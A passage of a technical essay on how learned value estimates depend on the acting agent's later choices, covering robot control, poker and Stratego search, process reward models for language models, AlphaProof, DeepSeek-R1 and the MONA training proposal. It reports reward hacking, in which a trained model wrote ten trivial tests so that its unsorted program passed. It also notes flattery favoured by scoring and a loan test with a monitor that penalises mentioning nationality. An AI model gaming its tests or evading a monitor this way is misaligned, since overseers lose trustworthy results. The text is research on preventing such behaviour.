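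The equation explains the test with the stronger policy well. Even a perfect value for TD-MPC2's weak network policy would be too low for a policy that performs several times better. The equation may not explain the late underestimation in the first test, since Spieler and Behnke say they followed Lin and colleagues' procedure there. The difference could come from the task, or from TD-MPC2's target, which takes the lower of two value estimates to guard against overestimation. Spieler and Behnke suspect that the mechanism is more complicated than a steady overestimate.

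Learned values can also overestimate the return of the acting planner itself. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, a similar system that normally acts without one. This made MR.Q perform worse, although its model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. They traced the problem to this overestimation and largely fixed it by training several value networks and using the lowest estimate.

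Imitation doesn't remove the error either. Ye and Elsheikh compared bootstrapped MPC's values with the planner's real returns on the humanoid running task and found average errors of 55% to 82% at three points in training. They attribute this to the network policy being a single bell curve. The planner samples at random, so two runs from the same state can settle on quite different good actions, and a single bell curve can't represent both. Their method replaces the bell curve with a diffusion model, which can represent both, and its values were more accurate. But the bell curve can explain only part of bootstrapped MPC's error, because BOOM, another method that uses one, got its error down to 29% by the end, when bootstrapped MPC's was 76%.

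### Values for a policy that nobody follows

TD-MPC2's setup looks useful for an influence-blind planner, because the leaf value no longer assumes that the acting agent will keep choosing actions after the search stops. A designer could also replace the network policy with a fixed default. In the preparing example, LCDT needs the value of the prepared state under a policy that finishes the job with probability 0.0475. That value is 0.475, and a network trained on a target like TD-MPC2's could in principle learn it while a very different planner acts.

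The separation deals only with the agent's influence on its own later choices. If customers respond to flattery, the recorded rewards and states will still reflect their response. The agent's influence on its training data also becomes a bigger problem, because the value now depends on actions the planner may never take.

Suppose the planner always finishes the job once it has prepared. Its data then contains no case of preparing and leaving the job undone, which is worth 0. If the value network estimates 8 for that case, the prepared state gets a value of 0.0475 × 10 + 0.9525 × 8, or about 8.1. Preparing then scores about 7.1, so the planner prepares, although LCDT would not. In the prepared state it looks one step ahead, finds the real reward of 10, and finishes. More experience of this kind would never expose the wrong estimate, just as the planner in Lin and colleagues' graph never visits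 the overrated state from the left.

Keeping the network policy near the planner reduces such errors, but it also makes the value depend on the acting agent again, which the designer wanted to avoid. The alternative is to let the default policy act in some episodes, as Lin and colleagues did for their measurements, and train on the resulting data. This lowers performance and requires a default policy that is safe to run.

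Measuring disagreement among several value networks is an easier way to spot likely value errors. For bootstrapped MPC on Dog Run, Spieler and Behnke found that episodes with more disagreement tended to have larger value errors (a rank correlation of 0.68) and much lower returns (−0.88). But networks trained on the same records can also produce similar wrong values. Using disagreement to steer the planner is harder. When Spieler and Behnke made TD-MPC2's planner avoid sequences with high disagreement, its average score on eight humanoid tasks fell from 761 to 166, almost entirely because it failed at one task, reaching for a point.

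## Poker search: values that depend on how the agent is known to play

In the systems described so far, a value estimate could depend on what the agent would do after the search stopped. In poker, the value of a position also depends on what the agent would have done earlier with other cards, because opponents use its habits to guess its hand.

Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and one bet left to make. The agent holds a winning hand half the time and a losing hand otherwise, and only the agent knows which. It can bet 100 chips, and the opponent then folds or calls. The agent always bets a winning hand, and it bluffs with a losing one with probability *b*. If it doesn't bet a losing hand, it gets nothing. Against an opponent who folds to every bet, the agent averages 50 + 50*b* chips per deal. Against one who always calls, it averages 100 − 50*b*. An opponent who knows *b* will choose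 whichever is worse for the agent, which leaves it with

$$\min(50 + 50b,\; 100 - 50b)$$

This is highest at *b* = ½, where the agent averages 75. With the same cards and the same bet, a bluff gains 100 chips if the agent is known to bluff less than half the time and loses 100 if it is known to bluff more often. So a value network that receives only the cards and the bets can't be right in both cases.

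In *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) call this the backward dependence problem. Chess and Go don't have it, because the value of a position under best play doesn't depend on how the players reached it.

### Rock-paper-scissors with higher stakes

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows how this can make an ordinary look-ahead search fail. In the paper's version of rock-paper-scissors, the stakes double if either player chooses scissors. Player 1 chooses first, and player 2 then chooses without seeing player 1's choice. The table gives player 1's payoffs, and player 2 gets the negative of each.

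| Player 1 | Player 2: rock | Player 2: paper | Player 2: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The best policy for both players is to choose rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20% of the time. Against an opponent who plays this way, player 1's three moves are worth

$$\begin{aligned} \text{rock:}\quad & 0.4(0) + 0.4(-1) + 0.2(2) = 0 \\ \text{paper:}\quad & 0.4(1) + 0.4(0) + 0.2(-2) = 0 \\ \text{scissors:}\quad & 0.4(-2) + 0.4(2) + 0.2(0) = 0 \end{aligned}$$

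In a one-step search, these leaf values give all three moves a value of zero, so they don't favour 40/40/20 over any other mixture. AlphaZero's search would return its policy prior unchanged, because the solution that Grill and colleagues derived equals the prior when all the values are equal. This is true even if the prior is to play rock every time, which loses a point per game to an opponent who notices.

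Brown, Sandholm and Amos trace the error to the assumption that player 2 keeps playing a fixed strategy. The search is influence-blind about its policy, because it ignores how player 2 would adapt if the agent's policy changed. Player 2 is influenced by knowing that policy, but never sees the move. LCDT therefore wouldn't change anything here, because no causal link runs from the move to player 2's decision.

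In real poker the mistake weakens play but is not always disastrous. Brown, Sandholm and Amos tested a search with one fixed value per leaf against two champion programs that play from precomputed tables. The search lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets) and roughly tied with Slumbot. Their own method, which lets the opponent choose at each leaf among several strategies for the rest of the game, beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6 thousandths and Slumbot by 11.

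Programs that play from tables can't adapt, so the researchers also measured the policy's exploitability in a smaller poker game, which is how much more a perfectly adapted opponent would win against it than against equilibrium play. After an unfamiliar bet size, search with a single value per leaf was more exploitable than treating the bet as one of the nearest familiar sizes. With 16 values per leaf, search was almost as hard to exploit as if the program had prepared for that bet in advance.

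### Making the policy part of the state

The other repair is to give the value network the missing information. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a game in which each player holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. Suppose that only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, and the referee draws an action from the probabilities for the card the player actually holds. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the player holds each card. If everyone already knows the players' policies, this game is strategically the same as the original, but no player has private information.

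A position in the new game is a public belief state, which consists of what everyone has seen plus the probability of each private hand given the policies so far. With 52 cards and two players, there are 104 of these probabilities. A single move is a list of 156 numbers, three for each card.

In the altered rock-paper-scissors game, the public belief state after player 1's turn is just the mixture (*r*, *p*, *s*) of rock, paper and scissors that player 1 used. Player 2 picks the best reply to it, so its value to player 1 is

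$$V(r,p,s) = \min\big(p - 2s,\;\; 2s - r,\;\; 2r - 2p\big)$$

where the three terms are for replies of rock, paper and scissors. Always playing rock is worth −1, and an equal mixture is worth −⅓. The 40/40/20 mixture is worth 0, and every other mixture is worth less. (Weighting the three terms by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 always gives a total of 0, so they can't all be positive, and they are all 0 only at this mixture.) A search that can query *V* for different mixtures can therefore find the right one.

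This value assumes best play after the leaf, so it doesn't reflect mistakes the agent tends to make there. It still depends on the agent's earlier policy, and training can't remove that dependence because it is part of the game. The dependence would disappear if the beliefs didn't depend on anyone's strategy, which *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes to simplify the analysis. That assumption fails in poker whenever a bet reveals something about a hand.

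### How ReBeL learns

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues built this idea into ReBeL, a program that learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does. Its value network takes a public belief state and returns a value for every private hand each player might hold. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible private hands, so the input includes 2,652 probabilities, one per hand for each of the two players.

From the current public belief state, ReBeL builds a tree that extends a limited number of moves ahead. It then runs many iterations of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which tracks how much better each action would have done so far and shifts probability towards those that would have done better. Every iteration changes the policies in the tree, which changes the beliefs at the leaves, so ReBeL queries the value network again each time. The policies keep changing, but their average approaches a Nash equilibrium,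 in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

ReBeL averages the root values over the iterations and uses the result as a training target for the value network. It then picks a random iteration, follows that iteration's policy to a leaf, and searches again from there, repeating this until the game ends. During training, one player acts at random a quarter of the time. The targets are bootstrapped, like MuZero's in Atari.

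For two-player zero-sum games, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues proved that the error in the values is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of CFR iterations. This bound holds for every public belief state that can arise in play, but it assumes an idealised memory instead of a neural network. A second theorem shows that, with an imperfect network, the network's error and the number of iterations limit the gap between ReBeL's policy and an equilibrium.

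### When nobody announces a policy

Real opponents don't announce their policies, so the program has to assume one, and this can go wrong even if its values are perfect. Suppose ReBeL is player 2 in the altered game and calculates that player 1 plays rock 40.01% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 20%. Paper is then a best reply, with an average gain of 0.0001 (rock does equally well). If ReBeL therefore always plays paper, an opponent who expects this can play scissors and win 2 points every time.

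Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues explain that announcing policies changes the game. Once player 1 has committed to 40/40/20, all of player 2's replies are equally good, and player 1 can't punish a careless one, though it could in the original game. They prove that equilibrium play in the announced game can correspond to a policy in the original game that is as exploitable as possible. They fix this by adding a small bonus for randomness, which leaves only one equilibrium.

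ReBeL instead stops the search at a random iteration and assumes that both players follow the policies from that iteration. It may then play pure rock in one game and pure paper in the next, which is harmless if it plays each move with the right frequency and the opponent can't predict which one it will play.

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) uses a third method. From the previous search, its program, also called Student of Games, stores what the opponent could have secured with each possible hand. In the next search, the opponent may take that amount instead of playing on, so the new policy can't give more away. The program grows its tree towards promising moves, partly with AlphaZero's PUCT formula, and finds the policy with a variant of CFR.

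### Results in poker and other games

ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a top professional, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. It also beat Slumbot by 45 and Baby Tartanian8 by 9. A program designed to find weaknesses in poker bots lost to it by 881, but that program tries only a few kinds of bet, so its loss doesn't rule out other exploits.

In a smaller poker game where exploitability can be computed, ReBeL did about as well as 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. A value network trained on random beliefs instead of self-play learned nothing useful. The agent's influence on its training data still matters because the network, though it can accept any policy as input, is accurate only for beliefs like those the agent's self-play produces.

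Student of Games beat a later version of Slumbot by 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. It also won 55% of its games against the best earlier program at Scotland Yard, a board game about catching a hidden fugitive, even though it ran 400 simulations per move and its opponent ran 10 million. In Go, it won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero. Schmid and colleagues suspect that CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's search when both players can see everything. In such games each player has only one possible private situation, so the belief input never varies and the algorithm's values become ordinary position values.

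### Holding the policy input fixed

A separate policy input might offer a convenient way to make a planner influence-blind. A designer could always give the value network beliefs derived from a fixed reference policy, whatever policy the search is considering. The planner would then ignore how changing its own policy affects what opponents infer.

In the bluffing game, suppose the reference policy bluffs with a quarter of its losing hands. The opponent's best reply is to fold to every bet, so the planner calculates that each bluff gains 100 chips and always bluffs. It earns 100 chips per deal until the opponent adapts and starts calling, which lowers its average to 50, compared with 75 in equilibrium. If the reference policy bluffs with three quarters of its losing hands, the opponent calls, so the planner never bluffs, and an opponent who adapts again can hold it to 50. In both cases the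 planner's policy has an exploitability of 25 chips per deal. In the altered rock-paper-scissors game, holding the input at 40/40/20 makes all moves look equally good, so the planner might play scissors every time and lose 2 points per game, the largest possible loss.

The first case should trouble a safety researcher more, because a planner with a fairly honest reference policy deceives more when it calculates as if nothing could damage its reputation. Fixing the input removes the agent's influence through its known policy, but the bet itself can still make the opponent fold. To remove both influences, the designer would also have to stop the opponent's reply from depending on the bet.

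Updating the reference policy to match the planner's latest behaviour doesn't help. In the bluffing game, the planner would alternate between always bluffing and never bluffing. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes the same kind of cycling in ordinary policy-gradient learning.

A designer can safely hold the agent's policy fixed if the opponent can still respond to it. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) computes what a policy guarantees against a best-responding opponent before improving it. Brown, Sandholm and Amos likewise keep the agent's play beyond the leaves fixed while the opponent chooses among strategies. Both methods account for exploitability by counting the agent's influence on the opponent, so neither is influence-blind.

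### Small steps from a fixed policy

The newest search for Stratego does hold both players' policies fixed, because no program can list a probability for each of the more than 10³³ ways a player can arrange the 40 hidden pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the search program, Ataraxos, which works without public belief states. A separate network, trained on the program's self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. For each prediction, Ataraxos tries out its possible moves, uses its move network to play both sides for up to 40 turns, and averages the resulting value estimates.

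These averages assume that both players have followed the self-play policy and will continue to. Choosing the move with the highest average would bring back the bluffing problem, so Ataraxos makes only a limited change to its policy. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, give the rule:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_y \Big[ \sum_a y(a)\,q(a) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(y, \pi) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(y, \rho) \Big]$$

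Here *q* is the average value of each move and π is the self-play policy. The first penalty limits how far the new policy moves from π, and the second pulls the new policy towards a reference policy ρ, which damps the cycles. Unlike its counterpart in AlphaZero, the first penalty has to stay however long the search runs, because the values are accurate only for policies close to π.

In the bluffing game, smaller steps leave the planner less exploitable. If it starts at *b* = 0.5 and moves to 0.6, its exploitability is 5 chips, compared with 25 if it bluffs every time.

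Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever. He knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. The result is decent evidence that Ataraxos has no flaw that a strong human can find in 20 games. It is weaker evidence about exploitability, which nobody can compute for a game this large. Nobody has published a test of Ataraxos against trained adversaries like those that beat KataGo.

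Strong play may not require explicit beliefs or search. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy for a real-time strategy game with hidden information using plain policy-gradient self-play. The policy beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Any dependence on how such an agent is known to play is spread through the network's weights, so a designer has no separate input to hold fixed.

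## Language models guided by scores from their own completions

A language model's later choices affect whether it solves a mathematics problem, even though no opponent is adapting to its habits. These choices can also directly affect the score of a partial solution, which developers often calculate by letting a language model finish the solution many times and recording the share of completions with the correct answer.

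Scores of this kind are used to train process reward models, networks that rate each step of a solution. (An outcome reward model rates only the finished solution.) Early versions learned from people who marked every step, which is slow and expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the people with completions. They defined a step's quality as its "potential to deduce the correct answer" and had a language model, the completer, continue from the step *N* times:

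$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{completion } j \text{ reaches the correct answer}\big]$$

The state *s* is the problem with the steps written so far, and the action *a* is the next step. The formula estimates the on-policy value $Q_\pi(s,a)$, where π is the completer. Like AlphaZero's value target, it averages final results and doesn't bootstrap. The process reward model then learns to predict these estimates from the text, so a search can score new steps without running completions or needing the correct answer.

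Definitions of the score often leave out the policy π. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, defines a step's quality as the probability that the final answer is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. That probability also depends on which policy writes the remaining steps, but the formula doesn't include that policy.

### A sound step that scores 0.2

Suppose a model can continue a solution either by making a clever substitution, which is correct but leaves some difficult algebra, or by trying a few small cases and guessing the pattern. The guess is right half the time, whichever model finishes the solution.

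| Next step | Success rate, weak finisher | Success rate, strong finisher |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Guess from small cases | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A search that uses the weak model's scores chooses the guess. That is the better choice if the weak model will write the rest, but if the strong model will, it lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5. A search that uses the strong model's scores chooses the algebra, which the weak model usually gets wrong, so if the weak model will write the rest, the chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.2. As with the dithering agent in the corridor, a step's score depends on what happens after it.

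Training the weak model on the solutions its search found would then mostly teach it to guess. The substitution could stay at 0.2 for a long time simply because the model gets so little training in the algebra.

Wang, Li and colleagues also used a cruder label, which is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. With eight completions from the weak model, the substitution gets a 1 about 83% of the time and the guess more than 99%, so the label barely separates them. More completions also make a wrong step more likely to get a 1. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the label is 1 in 34% of cases with four completions and 57% with eight. This fits what Wang, Li and colleagues found when they marked 160 steps by hand, where the crude labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more.

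Wang, Li and colleagues used their reward model to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, which raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training with an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%. But after training with their reward model, its scores no longer beat a majority vote at choosing answers. Before this training, using the scores to pick one of 256 solutions gave 37.3% accuracy on a subset of MATH, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote over the answers. Afterwards, the scores gave 41.1% and the vote gave 42.3%. They suspect that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the stronger model.

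### Is the step correct, or will the solution succeed?

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that completion labels conflate a success rate with a verdict on correctness. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained reward models on labels from completions, from a language model acting as judge, and from people, then tested each model in two ways. In ProcessBench, the model must find the first wrong step in a solution, and it gets a high F1 score only if it both finds errors in wrong solutions and doesn't flag errors in correct ones. In the other test, the model chooses the best of eight solutions.

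| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests. Completion labels were the worst for finding mistakes and the best for choosing answers, as one would expect of a value estimate. The differences in the last column are small, though, and a plain majority vote got 66.2%.

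*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces the errors to the finishing model. A wrong step gets a high score if the model later corrects it, and a correct step gets a low score if the model fails afterwards. A larger finishing model doesn't reliably help. Labels from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters matched human labels better (F1 of 0.70) than labels from general-purpose Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion (0.52 to 0.55). Wang, Li and colleagues had found that larger finishing models gave better labels. Perhaps their older models rarely recovered from a mistake, so extra ability mainly helped them complete solutions from correct steps.

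Xie and colleagues use another language model to look for completions that succeeded only by correcting the step, and they count those as failures. This raised their reward model's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. Repeatedly revising labels that differed strongly from the reward model's predictions raised it further, to 57.4. The Qwen team kept only solutions for which the completions and a judging model located the error at the same step. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 million such samples scores 73.5 in Xie and colleagues' comparison, though their own model was trained on only 128,000.

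Scoring a step only on whether it is correct ignores what the agent will do next, so it is closer to influence-blind choice than scoring by success rate is. Correctness alone is also a poor guide, because a step that only restates the problem is correct but makes no progress toward a solution.

### Choosing the model that finishes

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, accept that a score depends on the finisher and ask which finisher is most useful. They call it the prover, μ, to distinguish it from the model π that they want to improve. They also measure progress, the change in the prover's success rate when the step is added:

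$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$$

Their reason is that search has limited room. Beam search extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. A step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 can still beat one that raises it by 0.20, if the first started from a more promising position. Setlur and colleagues therefore score steps by

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

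where α sets the weight on progress. Using the model as its own prover adds nothing in reinforcement learning, because the standard update already contains that term.

A very strong prover is little better, because if it can succeed from anywhere, no step changes its success rate, so every step shows zero progress. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a model with a strong prover's success rates instead of the changes in those rates, the model learned to rephrase the question without ever solving it.

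One way to get a moderately strong prover is to sample *K* solutions from the base model and keep the best. If the base model succeeds with probability *q*, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. For two steps with success rates of 0.1 and 0.2, *K* = 4 raises the rates to 0.34 and 0.59, which are easier to tell apart. *K* = 32 raises them to 0.97 and 0.999, which are nearly the same. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, *K* = 4 worked better than 2 or 32 at every beam size.

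This kind of prover can't reverse the order of two steps from the same position, because its success rate always rises with *q*. In the substitution example, the weak model would still favour the guess. The strong model can reverse the order. If it succeeds 70% of the time before either step, the substitution counts as progress of +0.2 and the guess as −0.2. The combined scores are then 0.2 + 0.2α for the substitution and 0.5 − 0.2α for the guess, so the substitution wins when α is above 0.75. The substitution is a worse choice today for a weak model that has to finish alone, but in training it gives the model practice at the algebra.

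The best prover in the experiments was sometimes a weaker model than the one it guided. For search with a 27-billion-parameter model, a 9-billion model was a better prover than the 27-billion model. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion prover worked best for both the 2-billion and the 9-billion model. Search with the combined score was more than 8 points more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an outcome reward model. Reinforcement learning with the combined score was about 7 points more accurate than with outcome rewards and needed about a sixth of the samples. The provers stayed fixed during training, even though the models they guided soon became stronger than them.

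The progress term therefore doesn't depend on how the acting model currently behaves after the step, but the other term, $Q^\pi$, does. This means the combined score still reflects the agent's influence on its own later choices.

Later methods still use completion labels, but in different ways. *StepWiser* (2025) uses them to train a judge that reasons in words before it rates a step. *ProcessThinker* (2026) trains a model for images and text, and rewards each solution with the model's average success rate when it continues from points along that solution. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 59.7% with this reward and 57.9% when the researchers added a reward for the final answer. The result doesn't contradict Setlur and colleagues, since an average of success rates doesn't measure progress. The reward does encourage the model to steer towards positions from which it already does well.

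### AlphaProof: a value for the length of a proof

Formal mathematics removes much of the doubt about whether a step is valid. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, a user proves a theorem by entering commands called tactics that each turn the current goal into simpler ones. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that searches for such proofs in the style of AlphaZero.

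Each tactic costs a reward of −1, so the value of a state is minus the number of tactics still needed. If a goal splits into parts, only the longest branch counts. A state with two parts that need 3 and 7 tactics has a value of −7, which encourages the agent to split problems evenly. The search uses PUCT, as AlphaZero does, and converts a value *V* into a score between 0 and 1:

$$Q(s,a) = \gamma^{-V(s,a)-1}$$

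With γ at 0.9 for illustration, a tactic with 3 steps left scores 0.81 and one with 10 left scores 0.39.

The policy prior comes from a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained first on code and mathematical text and then on about 300,000 examples of tactics in human proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library. In the reinforcement learning that followed, 10% of the training data came from Mathlib and 90% from proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof's own search had found. The prior has more influence here than in chess, because a chess program can list all the legal moves, while AlphaProof can consider only the tactics that the network proposes. The search gets more proposals at positions it visits often.

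AlphaProof discards failed attempts, so its value network learns only from states in completed proofs. It learns how long a proof tends to be when the agent finds one, but it gets no examples labelled as dead ends, so its values could easily be too optimistic about hopeless states. Each search also stops at the first proof it finds, which may not be the shortest. The values therefore reflect the agent's later choices and its influence on its own data, much as in AlphaZero.

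An overoptimistic value does less damage in AlphaProof's search than in a game. KataGo could estimate a 99% chance of winning and lose its stones a move later. AlphaProof never has to commit to a tactic, because it keeps one tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier state. Lean rejects invalid tactics during the search, and a final check confirms the complete proof and the axioms it relies on. If AlphaProof badly overestimates a state, it wastes computing time and may miss a proof, but it doesn't output a false one.

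AlphaProof often fails to find proofs that exist. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips and 43.7% with twelve hours. It reached 58.3% after extra training on variants of each target problem, which took 500 chip-days per problem. In the 2024 Olympiad, it proved three of the five non-geometry problems, each after two to three days of this training.

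The checker also can't verify that the formal statement matches the meaning of the original problem. Hubert and colleagues' translation system correctly translated 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems on the first try, so experts wrote the formal statements by hand for the 2024 competition. Mistranslations did little harm in training, because they were still valid problems to prove or disprove.

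### Why tree search didn't work for DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried a similar loop for reasoning in ordinary language while developing its R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the developers prompted the model to divide its answers into marked steps and ran Monte Carlo tree search over them, guided by a pre-trained value model. They then trained the language model and the value model on the results and repeated the process.

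They ran into trouble when they scaled this up. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, so they limited how far each position could branch, which sometimes trapped the search in a poor line. The value model affected every step of the search, and they found it hard to train one accurate enough for the loop to keep improving. They also gave up on process reward models for large-scale training because steps in general reasoning are hard to define, automatic labels may be poor, and a model in training learns to exploit a learned reward. They relied instead on rewards for the final answer.

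The account is short and includes no measurements of the failed runs. DeepSeek says the failures don't rule out such methods, and that tree search can help at test time when paired with a value model trained beforehand.

AlphaProof shows that the loop can work at scale when the setting provides what DeepSeek lacked. A tactic is a well-defined step, Lean immediately checks whether it is valid, and the search merges tactics that lead to the same state. This merging may be more important than it looks, because ordinary text has no exact test for whether two steps are equivalent.

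In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) think a large part of the trouble is that the search counts different wordings of the same idea separately. If a model phrases one idea in five ways, each version gets its own exploration bonus. They proved that when every inferior approach comes in *m* equivalent versions, the search's long-run losses from exploring them are *m* times as large as they would be if the versions shared a count. Their method uses the language model's internal activity to estimate how familiar a step is, so similar steps share a count. Compared with standard tree search, using the method in both training and testing raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.96 points for one Qwen model and 4.37 for another.

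This is good evidence that tree search for language models had a fixable flaw, but it doesn't overturn DeepSeek's account. The search takes its values from checked final answers, so it avoids the value model that DeepSeek struggled to train. The same paper notes that training with tree search has often improved only modestly on GRPO, a simpler method that compares a group of complete answers to the same question. *DeepSearch* (2025) also builds tree search into training with checkable answers, and considers positions across the whole tree when choosing which to extend.

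Systems that use learned step scores provide more direct evidence against DeepSeek's pessimism. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) lists several that alternate between tree search and training, including rStar-Math. It adds that in mathematics the step scores have to be highly accurate. Such loops can evidently improve a model, but it remains unclear whether they would have scaled for R1.

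### When something responds

When a model writes a proof, only the checker responds, and it follows fixed rules. An agent that uses tools gets replies from other programs, and each completion includes those replies. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' method also beat standard tree search on seven benchmarks where the model looks up information, so search over completions can work for agents that use tools.

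Learned scores for such agents can still mislead a search. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tests a predictor that estimates, partway through a coding agent's run, whether the finished code will pass its tests. On 500 runs, the average score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, although the final outcomes being predicted were the same at every step. The predictor's error more than quadrupled. The paper recommends using the scores only to compare runs at the same step. A tree search that compared branches of different lengths would tend to favour the longer ones because of their length.

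A test suite's results depend on the code, but the suite makes no decisions, so LCDT would leave that link in place. None of the experiments above includes a person in a conversation, who does make decisions, so any claim about completion scores in that setting is an inference. If a developer scored the telephone seller's lines by simulating the rest of each call, the scores would favour flattery just as the learned leaf values did, provided the simulated customers respond to it. Conversations may also be harder to score reliably, since DeepSeek's developers found automatic rewards much less dependable for open-ended writing than for short answers they could check.

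If a fixed model wrote the seller's later lines, the score would stop tracking the acting model's habits. It still wouldn't be influence-blind, because the fixed model would read the current line and respond to it, as the frozen policy prior did in the preparing example. The score would be influence-blind only if the fixed model continued as if it hadn't read that line. For a mathematics problem, that would make the score useless, because later steps have to build on earlier ones.

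Text has an advantage over TD-MPC2's robots because a developer can restart a language model from any point in a solution. A chosen default model can therefore finish from exactly the states that the acting model reaches, which gives the value network real examples of the default policy in those states, so it doesn't have to extrapolate. This doesn't work with a live customer, because nobody can return to an earlier point in the call and try again.

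## Two training proposals: approval of single steps and chains of forecasts

When a step is scored by the outcome of the whole task, the score also reflects whatever happens after that step. Google DeepMind's MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) has an overseer judge each step in advance and keeps later results out of the training signal, so it avoids bootstrapping. Recursive forecasting, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead depends on bootstrapping at every stage except the last, training each forecast towards the model's own next forecast.

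### Replacing the future with an overseer's judgement

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method to prevent reward hacking, which is getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. The paper concentrates on hacks that need several steps, none of which would be enough alone. The method is meant to work even if the overseer never notices the hack.

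Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the whole return. MONA keeps the present reward but replaces all the later ones with a single number from the overseer:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The program cuts each recorded episode into single steps and trains on them as usual, so no later reward is credited to an earlier action.

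Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that the agent has an incentive to control the state and rewards of the present step, but not anything later. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step. Unlike an LCDT agent, it can learn to ask someone to open a door, because an overseer can see why the request would help.

The formula is closely related to a one-step search that uses the approval as its leaf value. If the approval is the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert. If the approval is the optimal value, the agent becomes optimal for the reward as written, which includes exploiting any hacks the reward allows. So MONA's safety depends on where the approval comes from.

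### Three tests

In the coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program. Its main reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes. A second copy of the model rates the tests for correctness, and this rating has a tenth of the weight. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it used a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

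Filan raised a good objection to this experiment in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Trivial tests can be perfectly correct, so rating tests for correctness wouldn't train the MONA model to avoid them. Lindner, one of MONA's developers, replied that the rating model probably also gave higher ratings to thorough tests, but that they hadn't run a version that rewarded only correctness. Both training methods used the same ratings, so the comparison still shows the effect of letting the later reward reach the earlier step.

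The loan test is about hidden information. The model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality always predicts the right answer, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality in the summary.

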